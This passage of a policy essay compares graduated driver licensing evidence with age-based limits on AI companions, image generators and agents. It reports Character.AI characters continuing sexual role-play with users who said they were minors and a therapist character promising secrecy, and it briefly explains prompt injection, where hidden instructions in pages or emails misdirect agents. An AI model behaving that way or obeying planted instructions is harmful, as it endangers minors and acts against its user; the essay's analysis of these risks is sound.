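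Allison Curry of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia led the team that evaluated New Jersey's decal law. Their first study, *Graduated driver licensing decal law* (2013), linked the state's licence and crash records. In the law's first year, the rate at which police cited novices for breaking the limits on their licences rose by 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 24%), and novices' crash rate fell by 9% (3% to 14%).

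The follow-up, *Long-term changes in crash rates*, compared the two years after the law with the four years before it, adjusting for petrol prices and for crash rates among drivers aged 21 to 24. The crash rate of intermediate drivers was 9.5% lower after the law. It had been falling by 1.8% a year before the law and fell by 7.9% a year afterwards. Curry's team estimated that 3,197 drivers avoided a crash over the two years. The state has more than 170,000 intermediate drivers on any given day (Insurance Journal, 2014), so roughly one in a hundred avoided a crash each year.

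The change was especially marked at 18 and 19. For 18-year-olds, the yearly fall went from 1.1% to 8.6%, according to *Boost Your State GDL* (2017), from the Philadelphia hospital's Center for Injury Research and Prevention. *Evaluating the Effect of GDL Decals on Drivers with Learner Permits*, from the same centre, reports that the decal changed neither learners' crashes nor their citations, probably because supervised learners rarely crash or break the limits.

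The decal requirement took effect on the same day as other limits, including the ban on driving after 11:01 p.m. (New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission, 2010). The before-and-after comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of these changes.

### Objections to the decal

Two parents challenged the law, but the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected their three arguments in *Trautmann v. Christie* (2012). The court held that a driver's age group is not personal information under the federal law that protects drivers' privacy. It also held that exempting young visitors from other states is not unequal treatment, because New Jersey's staged rules don't apply to them. Finally, it held that looking at a decal is not a search, because the decal is in plain view and people can usually judge a driver's age group from her appearance. Police still need a reasonable suspicion of an offence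 before they stop a car with a decal.

That last argument about age would be weaker for a label on an online account. Strangers often can't see a user's face, so the label might be their only sign that the user is a minor.

The parents also argued that the decal was dangerous, and the court left that question to the legislature. Opponents feared that predators would use the decals to pick out young drivers. WHYY's *N.J. court upholds decal law for young drivers* mentions one reported incident, in which someone impersonating a police officer stopped an underage driver. Daily Voice reports three incidents tied to the decals, from a partial survey by the state's Attorney General, and these may include the one WHYY mentions. The Attorney General admitted that the survey did not establish how many drivers used decals, so it could not give a rate. In 2012 the state's Division of Criminal Justice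 concluded that the rule had not put teenage drivers in danger. These reports make the fear look exaggerated, though they would miss any unreported incidents.

In a 2012 survey cited in the Philadelphia centre's fact sheet, just over half of intermediate drivers said they always or sometimes used the decal. With about half of drivers ignoring the rule, it seems an unlikely explanation for a 9.5% fall in crashes.

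### How often novices break the limits

If the decal worked as legislators intended, novices should have kept to the limits more often afterwards. Asking teenagers whether they break the law is unreliable, so Curry's team used multi-vehicle crashes in which only one driver was at fault. The drivers not at fault are roughly a random sample of those on the road. The share of blameless novices who were carrying too many passengers therefore estimates the share of all novice trips that broke the passenger limit. The estimate may be slightly high if a car full of friends makes a driver slower to avoid someone else's mistake.

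*Compliance With and Enforcement of Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions* uses data on 9,250 such drivers from July 2010 to June 2012 to estimate that intermediate drivers broke the passenger limit on 8.3% of trips and the night limit on 3.1%. Violations were more common among young men, among drivers from low-income and urban areas, at weekends, and in summer.

A larger study by the same research group, *Young Driver Compliance With Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions*, compared the years before and after the decal. Young drivers broke the passenger limit on 8.68% of trips before the decal and 8.31% after it, and the night limit on 1.75% before and 1.71% after. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The night figures are lower than in the earlier study, probably because this one counted only trips after midnight.

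So the decal did not reduce crashes by making more teenagers obey those two limits. *Measuring the Effect of the NJ Decal Provision on GDL Compliance* suggests that drivers with a decal may be generally more careful, or more likely to wear seat belts and leave their phones alone. An Australian study found that a substantial proportion of young drivers drove more carefully when they displayed one. Some drivers may also have driven less. The fall in crashes is fairly well measured, but nobody has shown why it happened, so it is hard to predict whether the same rule would work elsewhere.

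Police rarely act even when novices break the limits. WHYY's *A year later, N.J. law on teen driver decals still debated* reports about 1,800 summonses for missing decals in the law's first year, and more than four times as many for breaking the limits on hours and passengers. If each of the state's 170,000 intermediate drivers made only one trip a day, about 5 million trips a year would break the passenger limit. That is around one summons for every 700 illegal trips, and the trip count leaves out night violations. The calculation is crude, but a teenager would have little reason to fear being caught at any plausible number of trips.

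The crash figures are more striking because police at a crash had a report to write and a licence to check. Curry's team found that officers cited only 19.0% of novices who caused a crash while breaking a licensing restriction, and 10.3% of those who were breaking one but did not cause the crash.

### Parents as enforcers

Most novices keep to the limits although police seldom punish those who don't. Some have little wish to drive at 2 a.m., and some agree with the rules. *Views, compliance and enforcement of graduated driver licence conditions* (2014), a study of 1,599 young New Zealanders who had reached a full licence, found that they thought the conditions were important for safety. But parents are probably the main reason, because they often own the car, know when it left and have a fair idea of who is in it, while a police officer may see it for only a few seconds.

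Parents can only enforce rules they know about. Belsham et al. (2020) treat parents in Australia as possible partners for the police and find that many don't know which restrictions apply to their own child. Belsham et al. propose a legal measure that would support parents in arguments with their children and let police put pressure on parents who do nothing. This would help where parents are indifferent, but it could fall hardest on families with the least time to supervise. In New Jersey, low-income areas already had more violations.

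A gentler approach is to help families write the rules down. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health developed the best-known version, the Checkpoints programme. Parents and teenagers receive persuasive material about crash risk and sign an agreement that limits night driving, passengers and other risky conditions. They relax the limits at set points as the teenager gains experience. In randomised trials, parents who received the programme set stricter limits than those in comparison groups.

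*Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* (Hafetz, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) reports that parent-teen agreements have had promising but inconsistent effects on risky driving and no effect on crashes. The trials may have been too small, since crashes are so uncommon that detecting a modest fall takes thousands of families. How parents use the agreements may also matter. Some find them too business-like and drop them, while others impose the terms without asking the teenager, who then has little reason to accept them.

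Recording devices in the car give parents better information, but Hafetz and colleagues note that teenagers find them intrusive, which limits how many families use them. Parental controls on chatbots may meet the same resistance.

Hafetz and colleagues designed a broader programme, Drivingly, to deal with some of these problems. It starts in the learner stage and combines online lessons for parents and teenagers, two coaching sessions for parents, and a test drive with an instructor who gives feedback to both. Their protocol randomly assigns 1,200 parent-teen pairs in Pennsylvania to Drivingly or ordinary practice, and counts police-reported crashes in the teenager's first year with a licence. In earlier research, a similar test drive was linked to half the crash risk. That is a large effect for one drive, and the trial should show whether it holds up.

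### New rules in Northern Ireland and New Zealand

Northern Ireland began the United Kingdom's first graduated scheme on 1 October 2026, as Jervis reports in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*. Learner car drivers must now complete a logbook and a training programme, and wait at least six months before the practical test. After the test, new drivers display an R plate for two years, twice as long as before. New drivers under 24 also face passenger limits between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The scheme removes the old 45 mph limit for learners and new drivers, according to 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026).

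The learning requirements apply to new drivers of any age, while the passenger restrictions depend on the driver's age. People who were already learning can avoid the scheme if they pass under the old rules by 31 March 2027, but every learner comes under the new rules from 1 April (4ni, *Kimmins Meets St Colman’s Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch*, 2026). A rush of tests before the deadline could make the first crash figures misleading.

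In 2025 the government of New Zealand, where graduated licensing began, consulted on dropping the second practical test, which drivers take to move from the intermediate stage, a restricted licence, to a full licence. Drivers would instead have to go a period without offences. Police miss most violations in New Jersey, so a clean record may be weak evidence that a novice has followed the restrictions.

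Neither country has results yet. Researchers in Queensland had five years of crash records after the 2007 reform but could not cleanly separate its effect from that of the recession. Northern Ireland has fewer drivers, so a reliable estimate there is unlikely before the early 2030s.

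## Character.AI: closing companion chat to under-18s

Governments have used crash records to adjust the rules for young drivers over decades. Nobody had comparable records for chatbots when Character.AI closed companion chat, its main feature, to under-18s in the autumn of 2025. The company gave teenagers 27 days' notice. It went bankrupt less than a year later, which raised the question of who would get the teenagers' conversations.

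### How the service worked

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a state lawsuit against the company and both founders, a user creates a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and a language model then predicts what that character would say next from the description and the conversation so far. By August 2025 the service reportedly had more than 100 million characters. A user could talk to any number of them, whereas Replika, a rival, offers each user a single companion. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that the company also sent users emails from new characters to draw them further in.

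The model is meant to stay in character, so a character described as a therapist will talk like one. When two American consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested such a character, it said that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". Jones (2026) describes the test in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* and cites an MIT incident database that lists grooming and sexual role-play by the service's chatbots with users posing as minors.

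Test conversations like these show that a chatbot can behave badly, but not how often real teenagers encounter such behaviour, though some seem to have. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. In one, a user said that she had told a character she was underage and that it had continued to use sexual language.

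### The lawsuits and the cut-off

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI character. His mother sued, alleging that the service encouraged emotional dependence and lacked adequate safeguards for vulnerable users. Other families also sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026. Those cases therefore did not establish what caused the deaths.

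Character.AI had already given teenagers a version of the service that restricted romantic and mature role-play but still let them chat. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first and reduce the limit over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The company also promised a new age-assurance system to sort users into the right age brackets.

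In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company cited unresolved questions about how teenagers do, and should, use the technology. It was also concerned that chat might affect teenagers even "when content controls work perfectly" (Futurism, *Scratch That*). Better filters could make a companion suitable for 15-year-olds if the problem is what characters say, but if the problem is the relationship itself, only a limit on time or access would help.

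Futurism also noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the filtered version had failed or the company was no longer willing to accept the legal risk. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but there were doubts about how the company would verify ages.

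The number of teenagers affected is uncertain too. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said the service had about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% gave an age under 18 (*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). That is under about two million, not counting minors who claimed to be adults.

Instead of chat, the company offered Stories, interactive fiction built around users' favourite characters, which it launched in the week of the cut-off (Silberling (2025), in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Teenagers could still make videos and streams, according to a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, and parents could see reports on their child's activity and time on the service.

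In January 2026, Kentucky's lawyers alleged in a lawsuit that Stories still let minors set up scenes of explicit romance and violence, and that children could get back to open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also describes the age limits as easy to bypass, citing anecdotal signs that young people were still getting in. There seems to be no published count of how many minors the cut-off kept out.

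### Who gets the chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell or license its assets, including its users' conversations. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI named it in court papers, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. The terms put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge let the bid open the auction only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

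The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect the data, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI promised that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will transfer so that they can continue their conversations. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

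That promise protects only minors whom the company recognises as minors. The age gate gave teenagers a reason to pass as adults, and a 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate to keep chatting may count as an adult in the company's records. Her conversations would then go to the buyer. The company also hasn't announced what will happen to the minors' records that it doesn't transfer.

### What is known about the risk

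The strongest long-term evidence covers Character.AI users in general rather than teenagers specifically. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on any of the three in the first survey tended to score high in the second, and those who were still heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being.

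The effect is very small. In the second survey, users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on a scale like IQ, where the standard deviation is 15.

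Zhang and colleagues conclude that lost contact with people mainly explains the link between companion chatbots and lower well-being, but their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. After they allowed for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 remained between intensive use and well-being. Chance could explain it, but it is more than twice the size of the part explained by contact with people. They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so people who already saw little of others may have turned to chatbots, rather than chatbots reducing their contact. In addition, 63% of the original sample did not take part in the follow-up.

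*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika every day for three weeks or to play word games, which avoids the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use a companion. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

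This is reassuring about short, moderate use by people who did not seek out a companion, but much less informative about a lonely 14-year-old who chats for hours every night. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, so it would have missed an effect as small as the one in Zhang's survey. There seems to be no published trial of companions in adolescents, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for one that exposed them to a product suspected of serious harm.

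For a staged system, the average effect matters less than who is most at risk. The evidence on age is close to useless to a company choosing between 16 and 18 as the minimum age for companions. Namvarpour and colleagues treated everyone from 13 to 17 as one group. The only relevant result in Zhang's survey is that older users tended to be slightly more engaged a year later, which concerns use rather than harm.

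Sustained heavy use looks more important than heavy use at one point in time. Heavy use in Zhang's first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later; the link depended on people still using chatbots heavily by then. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites other longitudinal work that found heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, though this may be because lonely people chat more.

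Prior isolation is the risk factor with the most consistent support. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked intensive use and frequent confiding to lower well-being, particularly among people with little offline support. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that, among adolescents, chatbots with a relational manner appeal most to those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. Age-based tiers would miss this difference, because a lonely 17-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented 14-year-old.

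### Support, and losing it

The same isolation is the main argument against shutting teenagers out. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, young people described turning to chatbots when parents were unavailable, friends didn't know what to say and professional help meant waiting for an appointment. One tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that her assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and found the confidence to tell a crush. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research on students using chatbots, which raises the possibility that they are a lifeline for some in acute distress.

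Many of the posts also describe harm. Some users gave up sleep and schoolwork, some felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because the chatbot would seem hurt, and one had a panic attack when the site went down. Of the 3,930 posts, 1,553 mentioned the chatbot as an always-available source of support and 1,730 mentioned the harms of dependence, with some posts counted in both groups. Those totals can't show which is more common among teenagers, because the researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or with damage to the writer's social life. The researchers also inferred ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, so some of the writers may be adults.

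Parents may see little of how their children use companion chatbots. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts in forums for teenagers and for parents. Among posts that named a platform, 62% of the teenagers' posts named Character.AI, against 40% of the parents', though the parents' figure is based on only 25 posts. Parents also wrote less often about their children using AI for emotional support. Any learner stage that relied on parents to supervise would first have to help them see how their children use AI.

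Some teenagers who wrote about age restrictions wanted companies to block sexual material but still let them use chatbots for comfort and creative writing. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health, but they were now too young to use it. Others disliked the age checks, and one user left a platform that had asked for a face scan.

Before the cut-off, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children might be at risk of self-harm when their access ended, and asked the state to issue a public announcement (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). The Setzer case contributed to this concern. His mother had taken his phone away as punishment, and later understood his despondency in the following days as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A single case can't establish that losing access was the cause. Character.AI responded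 that it had consulted experts in teenage online safety and was reducing hours gradually.

There is now some evidence on the sudden loss of an AI companion, although not from teenagers alone. Do and colleagues catalogued 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI companion, including Character.AI's under-18 cut-off. For 19 with a clear date and enough Reddit activity, they compared posts in the companion's own forums from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after. Like the Queensland evaluation of driver licensing, the study is an interrupted time series. It uses unrelated forums, such as one about films, to account for general shifts in mood. Software trained on mental-health forums classified each post.

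Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the intensity of grief in the posts rose immediately. The response was worse on several measures when the change cut off the relationship itself and when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. Companies offered such help with only eight of the 30 changes.

These results probably overstate the distress of a typical user. People who are upset are more likely to post, and except where users lost a companion completely, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already drawn complaints. Two weeks is also too short to tell short-lived distress from lasting harm. But the direction of the results is consistent with what users write. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, considered the ban on minors necessary but found several users calling it "absolute hell".

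How a service ends access seems to matter. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do's team cites, found that warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their sense of loss, especially among the most attached. This supports Character.AI's decision to give notice and taper the hours. But in the roughly 800 posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues coded, people who believed a loss was final tended to reflect and move on, while those who thought it reversible kept trying to get their companion back. An age gate is reversible by design for a 17-year-old, who regains access on her next birthday, or sooner if she gives a false birthdate.

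No published study appears to have tracked how the minors shut out by Character.AI fared or whether they moved to other apps. The nearest evidence comes from other closures. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users, many of whom had tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found the same thing in the posts they read, with people carrying over chat logs and character descriptions. If teenagers behave the same way, some of their exposure to companion chat will have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

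### A minimum age and nothing else

In licensing terms, Character.AI set a minimum age of 18 for companion chat and gave all adults a full licence. It had no learner stage, in which a parent might have seen how a 14-year-old used a character, and no intermediate stage with limits on late-night use or romantic role-play. The filtered version and the two-hour limit could have become an intermediate stage, but the limit lasted less than four weeks and was a way of winding access down, whereas driver licensing loosens limits as the novice gains experience.

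An age gate can still reduce harm, because a person who starts using a companion chatbot at 18 is more mature than she was at 14. But if most of the danger lies in the first months of attachment, whatever the user's age, the gate only delays it until 18, when a parent is less likely to be nearby. To test this, researchers would need to compare new 18-year-old users with those who had started at 15. The sale would make that harder, since the buyer will receive the adults' histories but not the minors'.

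## Image generation and agents: two features with different risks

Character.AI closed companion chat to protect the teenagers who were using it, but image generators and agents can also hurt people who have never used them. Anyone designing a licensing system would need to know, for each feature, which uses are dangerous, who gets hurt and how often. Surveys now give rough answers for image generation, but there is far less evidence on teenagers and agents.

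### Sexual images of classmates

The most dangerous use of image generators among teenagers is turning an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual one, often with a "nudify" app that takes little skill and works in minutes. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) describes a case from October 2023 in which boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used faces from social media photos to make explicit fakes of more than 30 female classmates. The girls had to keep attending classes with the boys, and the school temporarily suspended only one of the boys. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes an Iowa case in which boys used an undressing website on roughly 50 classmates. One girl found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she eventually switched to online schooling.

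American law treats a sexual image of a real child as child sexual abuse material even when AI made it. A 15-year-old who makes one of a classmate may therefore be committing a felony, but the classmate needs protection more than he does.

### How common it is

The Common Sense Media survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 8% had made AI sexual content, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. Not all of it showed real people. Among the 231 respondents who had made some or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. The 63% includes the 22% who mentioned images of themselves, so between 41% and 63% mentioned a friend, a peer or a partner. The question also covered images that other people had made, so several respondents from one school could be describing images made by the same boy.

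Estimates of how many teenagers are victims differ much more. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 young people for *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025). Common Sense Media cites Thorn's 2025 research as finding that 6% had been direct victims. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports on a survey of 557 people aged 13 to 18 by Chad Steel of George Mason University, in which more than a third said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent.

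The lower figure looks more plausible. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, and 11% of those had seen some that showed themselves. That comes to about 5% of all teenagers. The estimate includes people who had made images of themselves but excludes victims who never saw the fakes. Steel may have recruited a different kind of sample or used a broader definition.

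The survey provides little basis for choosing an age for a tier. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were about as likely as those aged 15 to 17 to have seen AI sexual content (43% compared with 45%). The younger group was more likely to have received it from a friend or acquaintance. These figures cover seeing the images, not making them, but they don't suggest that the problem starts at a particular age after 13.

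Fear of these images also leads some teenagers who have never been targets to restrict what they do online. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat worried about appearing in one. Of those, 38% had become more careful about what they posted, 23% posted pictures and videos of themselves less often, and 9% had deleted social media accounts.

### Grok and the limits of age checks

Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X, gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). With a picture and a few words, users could make images of real people undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that users made at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

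After a public backlash in January, Grok stopped non-paying users from making or editing images. Virginia's lawyers argue that this made the abuse profitable. X also announced changes to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but the lawsuit alleges that users still could through Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* reporters found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok had still made sexualised images when users said the person pictured had not consented.

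X had written three annual risk reports under European law, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. The reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking their ages and controlling their access to the platform. This approach does not cover a 14-year-old who has no X account but whose photograph someone else has.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a case that the British regulator opened in January, covering both illegal images and children's access to pornography. Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography. X fixed this fault with better age checks, but they did not address the illegal images. In October Ofcom set aside the children's access duties without making findings on them, and kept investigating how X handles illegal content. It noted that the access fault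 was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

The company, formerly xAI and now called SpaceXSI, says that sexual content involving minors has no place on its services and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also brought at least three lawsuits against users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company filed the first, in July, it was facing suits arguing that the tool's maker was responsible. If courts held only users responsible, companies would have less reason to build safeguards that work regardless of who the user is.

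Virginia argues in its complaint that most large AI developers had already designed their products so that nobody could make sexualised images with them. Some providers add controls for minors, such as OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, which cover image generation for users aged 13 to 17 whose accounts are linked to a parent's. CHILD USA, a child-protection organisation, criticises these controls as optional and easy to get around. They could keep a daughter from making images on ChatGPT, but they do nothing to stop a classmate from making images with her photograph.

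### A ban for everyone

The European Union has banned the dangerous use of image generation for users of every age, with effect from 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making them. The second category can include general tools such as Grok as well as specialised apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

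Nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online on the day the EU's ban on AI nudification began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The first day is too early to judge whether the law works.

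Enforcement might work better against the services that lead young people to these sites than against the sites themselves. Among young people who had made deepfake imagery of others, 71% had found the technology through social media and 53% through a search engine, according to Education Week (2025). The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

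The table compares what each kind of rule could do about three people who want to make a sexual image of the same 15-year-old girl.

| Rule | Classmate aged 15, mainstream tool | Classmate aged 18, mainstream tool | Anyone using a nudify site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editing only from 18 | Stops him unless he gives a false age | No effect | No effect |
| Mainstream tools block sexual images of real people for all users | Stops him unless he finds a workaround | Same | No effect |
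| Legal ban on nudify services, enforced | Little extra effect | Little extra effect | Stops those who can't find another site |

False ages seriously weaken the first rule. In Thorn's survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 47% said they had used a service before reaching its minimum age. Of those, 63% had misrepresented their age.

### Passengers, pedestrians and people in photographs

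Driver licensing also protects people other than the driver, because keeping novices off the road at night or making them drive better reduces the danger to pedestrians too. Masten and his colleagues counted young drivers in fatal crashes whether the person killed was the driver, a passenger or a pedestrian, so their estimates include harm to third parties.

The comparison with graduated licensing fails for sexual images because practice doesn't make the activity safer. Someone who has used a nudify app for two years may only have become better at making convincing fakes. Closer parallels are drink-driving laws, which apply to experienced drivers too, and vehicle design rules. Creatives Unite's *EU Prepares Summer Law to Bar Children from Social Media* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared technology companies with carmakers, which have to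 fit seatbelts and airbags instead of leaving the job to parents.

Researchers would also have to compare whole schools. If they assigned pupils in the same school to strict or loose tiers and compared what happened to each group, a girl in the strict tier could become the victim of a boy in the loose one. The strict tier could then look ineffective even if it had stopped every boy in it from doing the same.

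### What supervised image-making would cost

A supervised version could let younger teenagers make pictures from written descriptions but not edit photographs of people. A company could apply that rule without deciding which results are sexual. But it would also stop a 14-year-old from repairing an old family photograph, putting her friends on a birthday card or changing a self-portrait for an art project. About four in ten teenagers in Pew's survey had made or edited images or videos with chatbots, while 8% in Common Sense Media's survey had made sexual content. Even if all of the 8% were among the four in ten, about four in five of the teenagers who made or edited images or videos would be restricted because of what the others had done.

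A narrower rule would allow photo editing and block only sexual results, for users of every age. Its drawback would be that the filter might wrongly refuse a swimming-team poster or a drawing for a biology lesson. Determined users would still look for ways around it, as Virginia says Grok's users did by openly trading prompts.

Another approach gives control to the person in the picture. After the Grok scandal, a coalition of American attorneys general asked the company to let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. This would protect a girl whatever the requester's age, but not if a classmate photographed her and uploaded the picture somewhere else.

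Parents' approval seems less useful here than in the learner stage of driving, since a boy who plans to make a fake nude image of a classmate is unlikely to ask for it. Only one teenager in five had ever discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult. Teaching may help a little. Of those who had seen such content, 82% already thought that making it without permission should be illegal, but 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". A lesson could correct that belief but may not change behavior, since driving courses improved knowledge without reducing crashes.

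### What an agent can do in a teenager's name

A teenager can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can act before she has decided anything. It reads a page or an inbox, chooses a step such as clicking a button or filling in a form, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. If a 15-year-old has logged an agent in to her email, her school account and a shop that stores her mother's card, it could send messages as her, submit her homework, spend her mother's money or forward a friend's private message to the wrong person.

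A fake shop that would fool a person may also fool an agent, and the agent may pay before anyone has checked the purchase. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or email. The agent may follow them as though they came from the user, because the underlying model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as text. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks can work. Developers have added defences, but none is complete.

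These weaknesses are in the agent, so the same planted text could misdirect an adult's agent too. A minimum age would mean fewer teenagers are exposed, but it wouldn't make the agent safer for the people allowed to use it. Age and experience could still affect whether the user limits what the agent can reach, questions an odd request or notices a wrong charge. People can probably learn those habits, which makes agents a better candidate for staged access than sexual images. This is still an argument from analogy, and it would take a trial to show that teenagers learn these habits from supervised use.

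Providers have used both age limits and parental controls. Anthropic's terms in 2025 required users of its Claude models to be at least 18, for both its chatbot and its agents. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT from 13, and when it released its Atlas browser in October 2025, it let parents turn off the browser's agent mode. This control helps only if a parent has linked the accounts and found the setting. Companies revise these rules often, so either company's may have changed.

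Legislators are worried about agents but have said little about how old their users should be. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* lists agents among the AI tools that need urgent action. The non-binding report it describes proposes a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents, but the press release gives no minimum age for agents and no figures on any harm they do to minors. The surveys of sexual images don't provide those figures either, because they measured what teenagers saw, made and shared rather than what agents did for them.

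To set an age with any confidence, a regulator would need to know how many teenagers use agents, how many actions those agents take and how often those actions cause a loss. Researchers could then calculate losses per action, as they calculate crashes per mile driven. Providers could supply some of these figures, though they might not be able to tell from their logs that a purchase was a mistake.

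### Asking before acting

A supervised agent could ask for approval before it acts. If buying a cinema ticket takes 30 steps and the agent asks at every one, the teenager or her parent will probably stop reading the requests long before the last. If it asks only before spending money, sending a message, deleting something or sharing personal details, there may be only one or two requests. Each request should show the actual seller, amount or recipient, because a misdirected agent could write a misleading summary.

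Parents have a good claim to approve an agent's purchases, since the card is usually theirs. Parental approval of its messages is harder to justify for a 16-year-old, who would lose private conversations with friends. She could approve the messages herself while a parent approved payments.

How much restricting agents would limit learning depends on the task. An agent that only reads and summarises pages would still help with most schoolwork, but a pupil who wants to run ticket sales for a school play or test a website she has built needs one that can take actions online. A practice mode with fictional shops and contacts and no real money would let her try these tasks, and the provider could include a few fake scams to see whether she noticed them.

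## ChatGPT and Roblox: sorting users by estimated age

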